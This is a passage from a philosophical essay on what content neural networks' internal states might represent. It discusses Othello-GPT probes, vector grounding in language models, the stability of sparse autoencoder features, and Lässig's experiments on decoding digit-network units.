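A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so if a network stores the two separately, the probe will do badly at finding colour even though the network contains the necessary information. Li and colleagues had concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated nonlinear form, but it was storing something slightly different in a simple form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the new result also helps to answer the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computes the board, because a linear probe could hardly work out the flips by itself.

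The alterations don't show that the network represents "mine" rather than "black". Those based on "mine" and "yours" left an average of 0.10 errors, hardly better than the 0.12 for "black" and "white", because at any given moment a disc that changes colour also changes owner. A better reason to think the network represents "mine" is that the rule for legal moves is the same for both players if you state it in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's, so a network that uses these labels can do the same calculation on every turn.

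But "mine" is a researcher's label too. Othello-GPT isn't playing for either side, since it predicts both players' moves. We could also define "mine" without mentioning players, using only positions in the list of moves. Apart from the four starting discs, and games in which someone has to pass, a disc is "mine" exactly when the last move that placed or flipped it came an even number of moves before the next one. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network that take information only from every second move, which fits this definition as well as it fits "mine".

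For a representationalist, these labels would make a great difference to the network's experience. After each move, the turn passes to the opponent, so every disc already on the board switches between "mine" and "yours", except those that have just flipped colour. The network would therefore experience a mostly stable board if the state represents colours, but most of the board would seem to change sides on every turn if it represents ownership relative to the next player. The network never received any information about colour, so even "black" can only mean something like "belonging to whoever moved first", not the colour that people see.

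### Board, moves or next tokens

The activations might instead represent the list of moves so far. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the moves and rules together determine exactly one board, so any information about the board is also information about the list.

For empty squares, the two contents can't be separated, because in any legal game a square is empty if and only if its token hasn't yet appeared in the list. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction their probe used for "empty" was nearly the opposite of what the network's first layer adds when a token has appeared (the average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite). So the state might represent that E3 is empty or merely that "E3" hasn't appeared yet. The second content also directly explains the network's success, because no token appears twice in a game.

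The board is a stronger candidate for who owns each disc. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares what a linear probe finds with what one could predict from a board on which no disc ever flipped. For "mine" and "yours", the probe reached 0.99 and achieved 92% of the possible improvement over this baseline. The activations therefore contain the results of flipping in an easily readable form. To describe them as representing the list, we would have to build the rules of Othello into the description. Some of the altered boards also can't be reached by any list of legal moves, so it is hard to say which list the altered activations would represent. A defender of the list could reply that each part of the state makes sense by itself and only the combination is impossible, as in a drawing of an impossible staircase.

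The content might instead be the set of legal next tokens, since this is all that training rewards. If the next move is equally likely to be any of eight, the network does best by giving each a probability of 1/8, for an average loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, whether or not it works out the board to get there. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. Altering its board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network may have two ways of finding legal moves, only one of which uses the whole board.

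Even if the state represents a board, it leaves out much of what a person would see. The four possible first moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4. Rotating the board 180 degrees swaps C5 with F4 and D6 with E3, and it turns every legal game into another legal game. So the network could not learn from a large set of random games which of two opposite corners is A1. People settle that by convention. A representationalist could reply that the content includes only the relations between squares, which would be determinate. But an experience with that content would present a board with no colours and no particular way up.

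Researchers who use the term "world model" don't usually mean to settle such questions. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), many now count an internal state as a world model if the hidden state of whatever produced the data can be reconstructed from it. By that standard, a plain copy of the moves would qualify, because anyone who knew the rules could reconstruct the board from it. *MetaOthello* also describes variants of Othello in which the same moves lead to different boards. Suppose one network learned two variants and was given an opening that is legal in both, with no indication of which game it came from. Its activations would be the same whichever game that was, so they couldn't represent one board rather than the other.

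### From board games to ordinary language

A language model's text is about much more than an Othello board. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands, learns which signals usually follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It might reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut, and Bender and Koller think it has no idea what the messages mean.

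Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a model's vectors can be about things outside text without relying on people to interpret them. They set two conditions. A state must carry information about the thing, and training or selection must have favoured the state because it carries that information. They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have said and written, and a language model gets information about uranium in the same way. The link between text and the world is looser than this suggests, though, because people also write about things that are far away, imaginary or no longer there.

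The second condition is harder to meet, because *pre-training*, the first stage of training, rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, tentatively, that this is sometimes enough. In Othello, the most efficient way to predict tokens is to learn the rules, so the network may acquire the further function of predicting legal moves, which concern a board rather than language. For ordinary text they rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, in which people rate a model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness. A second network learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as rewards for the model. On their view, this can give the model the function of saying what is true, and states that help it do so can be about the world.

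### When a matching structure counts

Another argument for worldly content is that activations often have the same structure as something in the world. In a 2021 study, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activation vectors. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match like this isn't enough for representation. Distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog wouldn't be representing asteroids. The colour match might also be a side effect of the model using statistics about colour words that happen to have the same structure as the colours.

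Williams therefore requires the system to *exploit* the match. Its later processing must respond to the relations between its internal states, and its success must depend on how well these relations match the ones outside. Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. Jack Merullo and colleagues found a vector that, when added to a model's activations for "Poland", led it to answer "Warsaw". The same vector turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, adds that attention heads compare vectors directly, so they can use relations that would otherwise not affect the output.

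To apply the second requirement, we have to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name capitals, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has, much as Shea does. A model that has only been pre-trained has the task of predicting text, while fine-tuning can give it the task of answering truthfully.

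Even a model that only predicts text might represent real capitals as a step towards its predictions. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start with the right answer and then change it. The structure of real capitals differs from the structure of the words, since "Sydney" may well appear with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does. To test which structure a model represents, Williams proposes adjusting its activations to match one or the other more closely and seeing which adjustment improves its predictions more.

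A 2023 study by Yida Chen and colleagues came close to this. When they pushed a model's activations away from a city's true latitude and longitude, its answers about which country the city was in became less accurate. But they didn't test the rival structure in the text. They also scored the answers for truth. By Williams's standard they should have scored them for probability, because neither of their models had been fine-tuned on human ratings.

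Of the views considered here, Williams's gives a representationalist the best chance of settling some of these contents by experiment. The experiment works only where the world and the text differ, so it would not help with others, such as those involving Othello's empty squares.

### Facts, word contexts or people's beliefs

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory gives a definite answer for a simpler system, Word2Vec. This early program learns a vector for each word, called a *word embedding*, by predicting which words appear near one another. Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's, based on what a signal's consumer needs, and concludes that the embedding for "Warsaw" describes the contexts in which the word appears, not the city. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". On Mallory's account,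 this sum is about the contexts of the four words, not royalty.

This seems right for Word2Vec, whose whole task is to predict words from other words. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* notes that Word2Vec has no attention heads or fine-tuning, so this needn't conflict with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of chatbots. A chatbot's vectors in later layers also depend on all the text so far, so they might represent something that a single word's embedding does not.

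*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a more sceptical case about chatbots. It argues that after pre-training alone, a model's states represent *co-occurrence statistics*, meaning how often words appear together. On this account, fine-tuning then shifts those states towards representing what people believe, as expressed in text and ratings.

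The Kraków example shows how this view differs from Coelho Mollo and Millière's. Suppose the people rating a chatbot's answers haven't heard that Poland's capital has moved to Kraków, so they reward "Warsaw". The chatbot's state is now inaccurate if it represents which city is the capital, but accurate if it represents which city people believe is the capital.

On Shea's theory, there is a good argument that the model represents people's beliefs rather than the facts. Training rewarded answers that the raters approved of, and the truth made a difference only when it affected their approval. The same reasoning favoured the coin over the end of the level. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that a model's training is connected to the world only through human raters.

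Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a child learning geography also gets approval for saying what her teacher believes. If the teacher is wrong about Poland, the child ends up with a false belief about Poland, not a true one about her teacher. This is a strong reply, but the child could already think about towns and countries before the lesson, partly because she lives in one. The dispute is about whether a language model can do anything similar. Their case would be stronger for a model whose rewards didn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as one rewarded whenever a program it wrote ran correctly.

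### Pictures and robot arms

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that training a model on pictures as well as text is enough to give it contents about the world. Their example is CLIP, a network that learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Its training rewards correct pairings, and a pairing can be correct whatever the world is like. Adding pictures makes it less plausible that all of the network's contents concern word statistics, but it also adds new candidate contents, such as patterns of pixels.

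Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't automatically help either. If another program turns the model's words into movements, and the model never learns from the results, its states have the same history as before. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more hopeful about recent models that learn from images, language and a robot's movements together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. They argue that training favours some of these models' states because they help produce actions that change the world in the right way.

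Much depends on how the training measures success. In their original paper, they imagined a model that learned to predict complete recordings of people's sights, sounds and movements. They said that even this model would have no direct access to the world, because it would only predict the next part of a recording. A robot trained only to copy recorded movements would seem to be in the same position. If it picked up a cup, its training would have rewarded it for matching the recording, not for getting the cup.

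Rewarding a network for results does more to narrow down what its states might represent. In a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, an agent explored a virtual room and learned the made-up names of objects, such as "dax". It then got a reward only if it picked up the object the researchers named. It couldn't have worked out which object to pick up from word statistics alone, so some of its states plausibly represented the object. Like the coin in CoinRun, though, the object existed only in a program. A physical robot trained the same way might represent real things, but its states could still represent a cup, a cup's shape or something it can grip, much as the toad's signal might represent food or a shape.

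### An experience of text

If a chatbot were conscious and all its contents concerned text, then on a representationalist theory its experience would present only facts about text. This would differ from the experience of reading, because the model receives each token as a number rather than as visible letters. If it wrote a vivid description of a sunset, its experience would present something like which words tend to go together, and nothing red. The description would therefore be no guide to what its experience was like, even if a person watching a sunset might have written every sentence of it.

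A representationalist could instead say that facts about text are the wrong sort of content for experience. Tye requires the content to be nonconceptual and available to affect beliefs and desires. Perhaps a model could represent how words are distributed without having the concept of a distribution, but it is less clear that the model has beliefs and desires for this content to affect. Dretske requires inherited sensory functions, which a network has only if its training counts as something like evolution. On either theory, a text-only model may have no experience, which would be a determinate answer.

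Representationalists face a harder problem if nothing settles whether a state is about the world, the text or people's beliefs. When the candidate contents were similar, such as two slightly different ranges of red, they could reply that both go with the same experience. That reply isn't plausible here. If a state might represent either the colour red or the contexts of the word "red", the first content would give the model an experience of a colour, while the second would give it either an experience unlike any that people have or none at all.

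## Sparse dictionaries of a language model: which parts carry content

Someone who is sure that a chatbot's states represent the world rather than the text still has to say which states do so. Biologists studying the toad could point to the T5(2) cells. A large language model's activation vector may have thousands of entries, and when the model processes a sentence about a ripe tomato, the vector may carry information about redness, roundness, fruit, grammar and much else. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats the identity of the vehicles of content in such models as an open question.

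The question matters to a representationalist because human experience presents redness and roundness as distinct qualities. If a model's experience did the same, it seems that one part of the vector would have to represent redness and another part roundness. (The examples here assume that the model can represent colours and shapes, not just the words for them.)

### More features than dimensions

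The simplest proposal is that each unit represents one thing. But single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Researchers therefore usually look for *features*, which are directions in the space of possible activation vectors. On the *linear representation hypothesis*, an activation vector x is a weighted sum of such directions:

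x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

The d's are the directions, and each z is a number for how strongly that feature is present. M can be much larger than the number of units, an arrangement that researchers call *superposition*. For example, two units can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only d₁'s feature is present, the activation vector is (1, 0). A later layer can test for each feature by multiplying the vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. This gives 1 for d₁ and −0.5 for d₂ and d₃, so replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only d₁'s feature. But if all three features are equally present, the directions add up to (0, 0), the same vector as when no feature is present. Superposition therefore works only when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at once.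 A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, which interfere with one another much less.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows a language model's features in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network that tries to find them by rewriting activation vectors as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

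z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The matrix W turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, the *code*, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of D is a direction, or one *item* in the dictionary. The autoencoder adds up the items in the amounts that the code gives, plus a constant c, and the result x̂ is its reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to reduce

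L = |x − x̂|² + λS(z)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. S penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A popular variant called *TopK* drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in each code.

After training, researchers label an item by looking at the texts that activate it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses an autoencoder with 34 million items and warns that some may correspond to whole propositions, or to attitudes such as goals, rather than to concepts. The loss rewards only accurate reconstructions from sparse codes and doesn't take into account how the language model uses the vector.

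### One activation, two codes

Suppose a dictionary contains the items (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives the last item a length of 1. The activation vector (1, 1) then has two perfectly accurate codes:

(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(1, 1) = √2 × (1, 1)/√2

If researchers have labelled the items "red", "round" and "tomato", one code describes something red and round, and the other describes a tomato. A penalty on the number of items would favour "tomato", but a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 could use either code. The preference for short codes comes from the researchers, not from the language model.

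Counting items doesn't always single out one code anyway. If the pair (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5 replaces the diagonal item, the vector (1, 1) is √5/3 times their sum, so that code uses two items, just like "red and round". *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a pair of this kind to prove that a stable dictionary need not give stable codes. It constructs a dictionary for which any accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different items for some inputs. So even if every training run produced the same dictionary, researchers could still disagree about which items were present in a given activation.

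### Training the autoencoder again

In practice, the dictionaries differ too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 items and received the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired each item with a counterpart in the other autoencoder, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall. They counted an item as shared if its cosine similarity with its counterpart was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the dictionary. Only 42% of the items were shared. In autoencoders with about 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the items in each had no match in the other eight.

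Some of the unmatched items still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is unlikely to arise by chance. The same standard would be lenient in the two-dimensional example, where "red" and "tomato" would count as the same item because their similarity is 0.707. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also checked whether matched items respond to the same tokens. For most of the settings they tried, the median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best.

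Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more detailed picture from 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of an autoencoder's items reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. The stable items also mattered much more to the language model. The researchers removed some of them from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Removing stable items did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. (They used four times as many because unstable items are active less often.)

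Which items a dictionary contains also depends on its size. Leask and colleagues took items from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 and added them to smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary must have been missing something. Others largely repeated what was already there. They then trained another autoencoder to approximate each of the 49,152 items in a large dictionary as a sum of about four items from a new dictionary of 2,304. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into items for science, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of an item's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right item out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the original items, so the Einstein item may well carry content that its parts leave out.

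Leask and colleagues also explain why larger dictionaries tend to combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six items, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine items, one for each combination, and use only the item "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine-item dictionary because it uses fewer items at a time, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

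### When the answer is unique

Under some conditions there is only one possible code. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give a classical one. Find the smallest group of items that can cancel one another out, in the sense that some weighted sum of them is zero. If the group has more than 2m items, no vector has two different codes that use m items or fewer. In the tomato example,

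1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0)

so three items are enough to cancel out. Codes with a single item are therefore unique, but codes with two items need not be.

Checking this for every possible group of items in a real dictionary would take far too long. Nelson and colleagues use a condition that only concerns items the autoencoder actually uses. Take the items that are active for either of two inputs, and any list of weights z for them. The squared length of the weighted sum must stay close to the squared length of the list:

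(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

Here δ is a small number. The tomato dictionary fails this condition because the weights 1, 1 and −√2 have a squared length of 4, but the weighted sum of the items has length 0. If two autoencoders meet the condition, reconstruct their inputs accurately, and receive inputs in which the items occur in varied combinations and strengths, they must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the items. Nelson and colleagues checked the main argument with the proof assistant Lean, and had to strengthen the assumption about variety.

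Nelson and colleagues also changed the autoencoder to bring it closer to these conditions. On artificial data made from a known dictionary, their best version gave almost identical codes in every run. On Pythia-160M, with standard TopK autoencoders, the items active in both codes for an input made up about 40% of those active in either. Allowing negative amounts raised this to 63%. Adding a penalty based on the new condition lowered it to 53%, and a more powerful encoder lowered it to 38%, although that version had the most accurate reconstructions. They suspect that training isn't finding the best solutions. They don't claim that a dictionary that met their conditions would be the network's true one.

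Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K items from one dictionary, and they call these items *atomic features*. They also assume that the items are distinct enough for the vector to determine its code (which items it uses, and how strongly), and that the inputs cover every combination of K features in many strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, no rival dictionary can do as well. None can use shorter codes, and one with fewer items must sometimes use at least twice as many of them for a single input.

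In the blue square example, suppose the first number is how blue something looks and the second is how square. The item (1, 1)/√2 can reconstruct (1, 1) or (2, 2) by itself, but not (1, 2). If blueness and squareness vary independently, a finite dictionary can't have an item for every blend, so it needs separate items for "blue" and "square".

The theorem doesn't show that atomic features exist, since it assumes that they do. To test the assumption, Peng and colleagues derived predictions from it and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 items on two *embedding models*, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the items in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their items, compared with at most 15% for an older method, principal component analysis. Broad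 items could also return after splitting. A small dictionary had an item for words beginning with "a", medium-sized ones replaced it with items for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", and the largest had both kinds. (The broad item didn't disappear at all if the smaller dictionaries could use as many items per text as the largest.)

These results count against the view that larger dictionaries just keep splitting features more finely. They are weaker evidence that the features are atomic, because 30% of the items didn't persist, and items could persist simply because they are useful for compressing similar texts. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on the internal activations of a model that generates text.

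### From an unstable method to indeterminate content

The claim that a language model's content is indeterminate is much stronger than the claim that sparse autoencoders are unstable. An intermediate claim is that the network has no privileged parts, meaning that no fact about the network makes one way of dividing it up correct.

Instability shows that there are no privileged parts only if the rival dictionaries are equally good and nothing else about the network favours one of them. They may not be equally good. Paulo and Belrose think the dictionaries differ because the loss has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment would improve even if a much better one exists elsewhere. Stability also depends on the researchers' settings. For the same layer of the same network, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of items were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and only 3% with k = 256.

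Gerasimov and colleagues constructed a case in which the method was unstable but the parts definitely existed. They made artificial vectors by adding up eight items at a time from a list of 100, of which 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but items they found in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The unstable items in GPT-2 look similar in that individual items rarely reappear, but the region of activation space they span does. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable item.

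Stability also doesn't prove that the parts are privileged, because a method's own biases can make it give the same answer every time. Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. When they trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable items collapsed, so stability seems to depend on something the network learned. A plausible label isn't good evidence that an item reflects learning, since items from the random network could also score highly in automatic tests of how well a label fits.

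Even if the network has no privileged parts, its content is indeterminate only if content belongs to the parts and different ways of dividing the network would give it different contents overall. If the diagonal item represents tomatoes, the two codes for (1, 1) differ in content, because a red ball is red and round but isn't a tomato, whereas they describe the same thing if the item only represents things that are both red and round.

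### The whole vector and what later layers use

The representationalist's best reply is that content belongs to the whole activation vector, so different dictionaries only redescribe the same vector. Two surveyors using different grids will give different coordinates for the same church, but that doesn't make its location indeterminate. Similarly, (1, 1) is a single state of the network, and a tracking theory can assign it content based on what it covaries with, or has the function of indicating, without first dividing it into parts.

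In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) defends a related view of networks that scientists use as models. He argues that such a network represents its target in a highly idealized way, and that there is no good reason to believe its units or layers represent individual aspects of the target. He asks whether the parts correspond to anything in the target, not what functions they have, and he wrote before most of the research on sparse autoencoders. The stable items in GPT-2 are some evidence for the kind of correspondence he doubted, though not at the level of units.

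Another version of the reply allows for parts, but identifies them by what later layers use. If one later unit responds to the first number in the vector and another responds to the second, redness and roundness separately affect what the network does. If the only later unit responds to the sum of the two numbers, then (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all have the same effect, and the network doesn't use the distinction between redness and roundness.

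Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for a part of a network to represent something. The part must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information, and the part must be able to misrepresent. They describe a network that receives two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. No group of units stood for "these two are the same", but researchers found directions that did by rotating the axes of the layer. A vehicle, meaning the thing that does the representing, can therefore be quite abstract. Following Shea, Geiger and colleagues suggest that it could be a set of points in the space of possible activation vectors.

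This helps the representationalist, because one vector can belong to many sets. It can be in the sets for blue things, square things and blue squares, and these contents don't conflict. As Bergman argued about the toad, having several contents isn't the same as having no definite content. The representationalist could then exclude arbitrary sets, such as one for things that are blue or triangular, by counting only the sets that later layers have the function of using. But this brings back the problem of deciding which function training selected.

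The appeal to use doesn't always give one answer. Geiger and colleagues describe a simple circuit that performs the same task with two internal variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for the final answer. No variable stands for whether the second pair matches, but this can be worked out from the other two. Whether the circuit represents this information depends on which ways of redividing the circuit we allow, and they think that should depend on what we want from an explanation. As with the toad, a representationalist can't let the researcher's purposes decide what is represented.

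### Red here and round there

A person who sees a tomato can attend to its colour or its shape, and notice that a strawberry has the same colour but a different shape. If the content of the model's experience belongs to the whole vector, the representationalist still has to explain how the experience could contain distinct qualities.

She could appeal to relations between vectors. If (1, 1) represents something red and round and (1, 0) something red but not round, the two vectors differ only in the second number. But someone who used (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5 as axes would say that they differ in two respects, and the vectors alone don't determine which description is right. The best reason to prefer "red" and "round" is that many things have one quality without the other, so activation vectors often lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1). The uniqueness theorems rely on similar variety. This reason depends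 on which vectors the network produces on other occasions, but a tracking theorist already accepts that content depends on more than the present state.

If redness and roundness had always occurred together in training, there would be no such reason. The representationalist could then say that the model's experience has one quality where ours has two, which would be strange but not indeterminate.

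Scenes with more than one object are harder. Suppose a network receives a picture of a blue square and a red circle, and its activation vector is the sum of four directions:

blue + square + red + circle

A blue circle and a red square would produce the same vector as a blue square and a red circle. In Leask and colleagues' six-item dictionary, this vector has one code, with the items for blue, red, circle and square all active. If each item in the nine-item dictionary is just the sum of a colour and a shape, the vector has two codes there: "blue square" with "red circle", and "blue circle" with "red square". These codes describe different scenes, which a person would experience differently.

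On the whole-vector view, the content is only that something is blue, something is red, something is square and something is circular. This content is determinate. But if it fixed the character of the network's experience, the network would experience two colours and two shapes without experiencing either colour as belonging to either shape, which is hard to imagine. If the representationalist insists that every experienced colour must belong to a shape, the experience would be indeterminate, because the vector does not determine which shape the blue belongs to.

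A network can avoid the problem by using a separate direction for each pair, such as one for "blue on the left" and another for "blue on the right". Language models also have a separate activation vector for each token, so when a model reads "a blue square and a red circle", the vector for "square" could encode blue and the vector for "circle" could encode red. The pairing would then be determinate and wouldn't depend on the choice of dictionary, because the separate vectors are part of how the model works.

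But the whole-vector reply would no longer be enough, since no single vector would represent the whole scene. The representationalist would have to explain how the contents of several vectors combine and why they belong to one experience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* also raises the question of how simple vehicles combine into complex ones, such as those that represent facts. A tracking theory that only specifies what each vector represents doesn't answer that question.

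## Digit networks and converging models: whether shared structure fixes content

A representationalist who can't read the content off any single vector might look instead at how a network's parts are related. On this view, a state might represent red because of its place among the network's other states, close to the state for orange and far from the one for green. Such *structural content* would be narrow, so the copied and handmade game-playing agents would no longer be a problem. Tye and Dretske would have to give up their theories of content to accept this, but Chalmers and others already think experience has narrow content.

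### Finding the digits from the weights

Francesco Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether relations inside a network can settle what its units represent. The starting point is a contrast between computer files and experiences. The same string of bits is a picture if a program reads it as a JPEG and a sound if a program reads it as an MP3. But if brain states alone determine experience, the state that gives someone an experience of a red square can't equally well give her one of a green square. Lässig concludes that the states behind experience must represent things unambiguously, and measures ambiguity as a *conditional entropy*:

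H(I|R) = average over r of −Σ p(i|r) log₂ p(i|r)

Here r is a representation, i is a possible interpretation of it, and p(i|r) is the probability that i is correct. The ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, if ten interpretations are equally probable, and 0 if one is certain.

Lässig trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had ten output units, one per digit, with 50 incoming weights each. Some networks were trained in the ordinary way and others with *dropout*, which switches off a random 20% of the units in the middle layers at each training step. Lässig then shuffled the output units and tried to work out from the weights alone which unit went with which digit.

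The method compares the units with one another. If w₁ and w₂ are the lists of weights for two units, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

s₁₂ = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The similarities between the ten units' weights form a ten-by-ten table. A handwritten 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so the units for 4 and 9 should have fairly similar weights. Lässig made a reference table by averaging the tables of five networks whose units had known labels. For each of ten test networks, a program then tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the units and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference.

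The program identified every unit in all ten networks trained with dropout. It identified 38.3% on average in ordinary trained networks and 10% in untrained ones, which is what guessing would give. The two kinds of trained network were almost equally good at recognising digits. The results for ordinary networks varied about as much as they could (the standard deviation was 0.44), so the program probably identified nearly all the units in some of them and almost none in others.

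Ten networks is a small sample. A method that failed on one network in five would still succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Lässig also trained a separate network to identify units from the similarity tables. On 200 networks not used in its training, its accuracy was about 75% with dropout and 25% without.

With only two output units, this second method did no better than chance, and no method could. The table for two units is

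(1, s)
(s, 1)

and swapping the units leaves it unchanged. Three units can be enough. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 between the units for 4 and 9, 0.2 between those for 1 and 9, and 0.1 between those for 1 and 4. The unit for 1 is the one outside the most similar pair, and the unit for 9 is the member of that pair closer to it. If 1 were equally similar to both, however, nothing in the table would distinguish 4 from 9. A creature with only two colour sensations would be in the same position as the network with two units. On a purely structural theory, nothing would make one sensation the experience of red and the other the experience of green.

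### What the labels contributed

Without the labels on Lässig's five reference networks, the search could show that the third unit in one network corresponds to the seventh in another, but not that either represents the digit four. Similarly, someone who can't read Chinese could match the pages of two copies of a Chinese book without learning what the story was about. The labeled reference networks are like a copy that has already been translated, which the reader could use to translate the other.

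The entropy calculation also assumes that one interpretation is correct, since it measures uncertainty about which one is. The experiment defined the correct interpretation as the digit assigned to the unit in training, and the only alternatives were the other nine digits. Suppose a unit could also represent a written shape rather than a number. If both are equally probable for every unit, 1 bit of ambiguity remains however well the search works. If nothing makes either interpretation correct, the content is indeterminate rather than merely uncertain, and entropy is the wrong measure.

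The structure does count against some candidates, because it reflects what the pictures look like rather than what people call them. Suppose someone swapped two labels before training, so that pictures of a 4 had the label "9" and pictures of a 9 had the label "4". The two output units would exchange roles. Lässig's method would identify the unit that responds to pictures of a 4 as the unit for 4, even though the network's makers had called it "9".

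Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures H(I|R,C), where C is background knowledge, such as the fact that the network was trained on MNIST. A decoder trained on many kinds of network might be able to infer this background. In one test, a decoder used output weights to distinguish networks trained on digits from those trained on clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks. But that decoder had only two options and had been trained on labelled examples of both. Lässig's argument began by treating bit strings as ambiguous, even though a program can also learn to tell JPEG files from MP3 files by the patterns in their bits.

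Lässig answers the objection that all these methods are external decoders by arguing that they discover structure, whereas the JPEG format imposes a convention. The methods do discover the similarities, which are facts about the weights, but it doesn't follow that the similarities are about digits.

The experiment is also hard to apply to narrow content, which depends only on what is inside a network. The low score for ordinary networks shows that their structures often differ from the reference, but each could still have a definite structure of its own. If content is narrow, a network that matched no other could have content as determinate as any. Good evidence about how far separately trained networks agree, which the experiment does provide, therefore doesn't show whether the content of each one is determinate.

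Lässig also tried to locate the input units, which is closer to a question about experience, since things appear at places in the visual field. A decoder given the weights of ordinary networks explained 84% of the variation in how far each unit's pixel was from the centre of the picture. It explained only 70% for networks trained with dropout, so dropout doesn't make everything easier to decode. Distance from the centre also doesn't determine direction, since a pixel ten places to the left of the centre is as far from it as one ten places to the right.

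### Newman's objection

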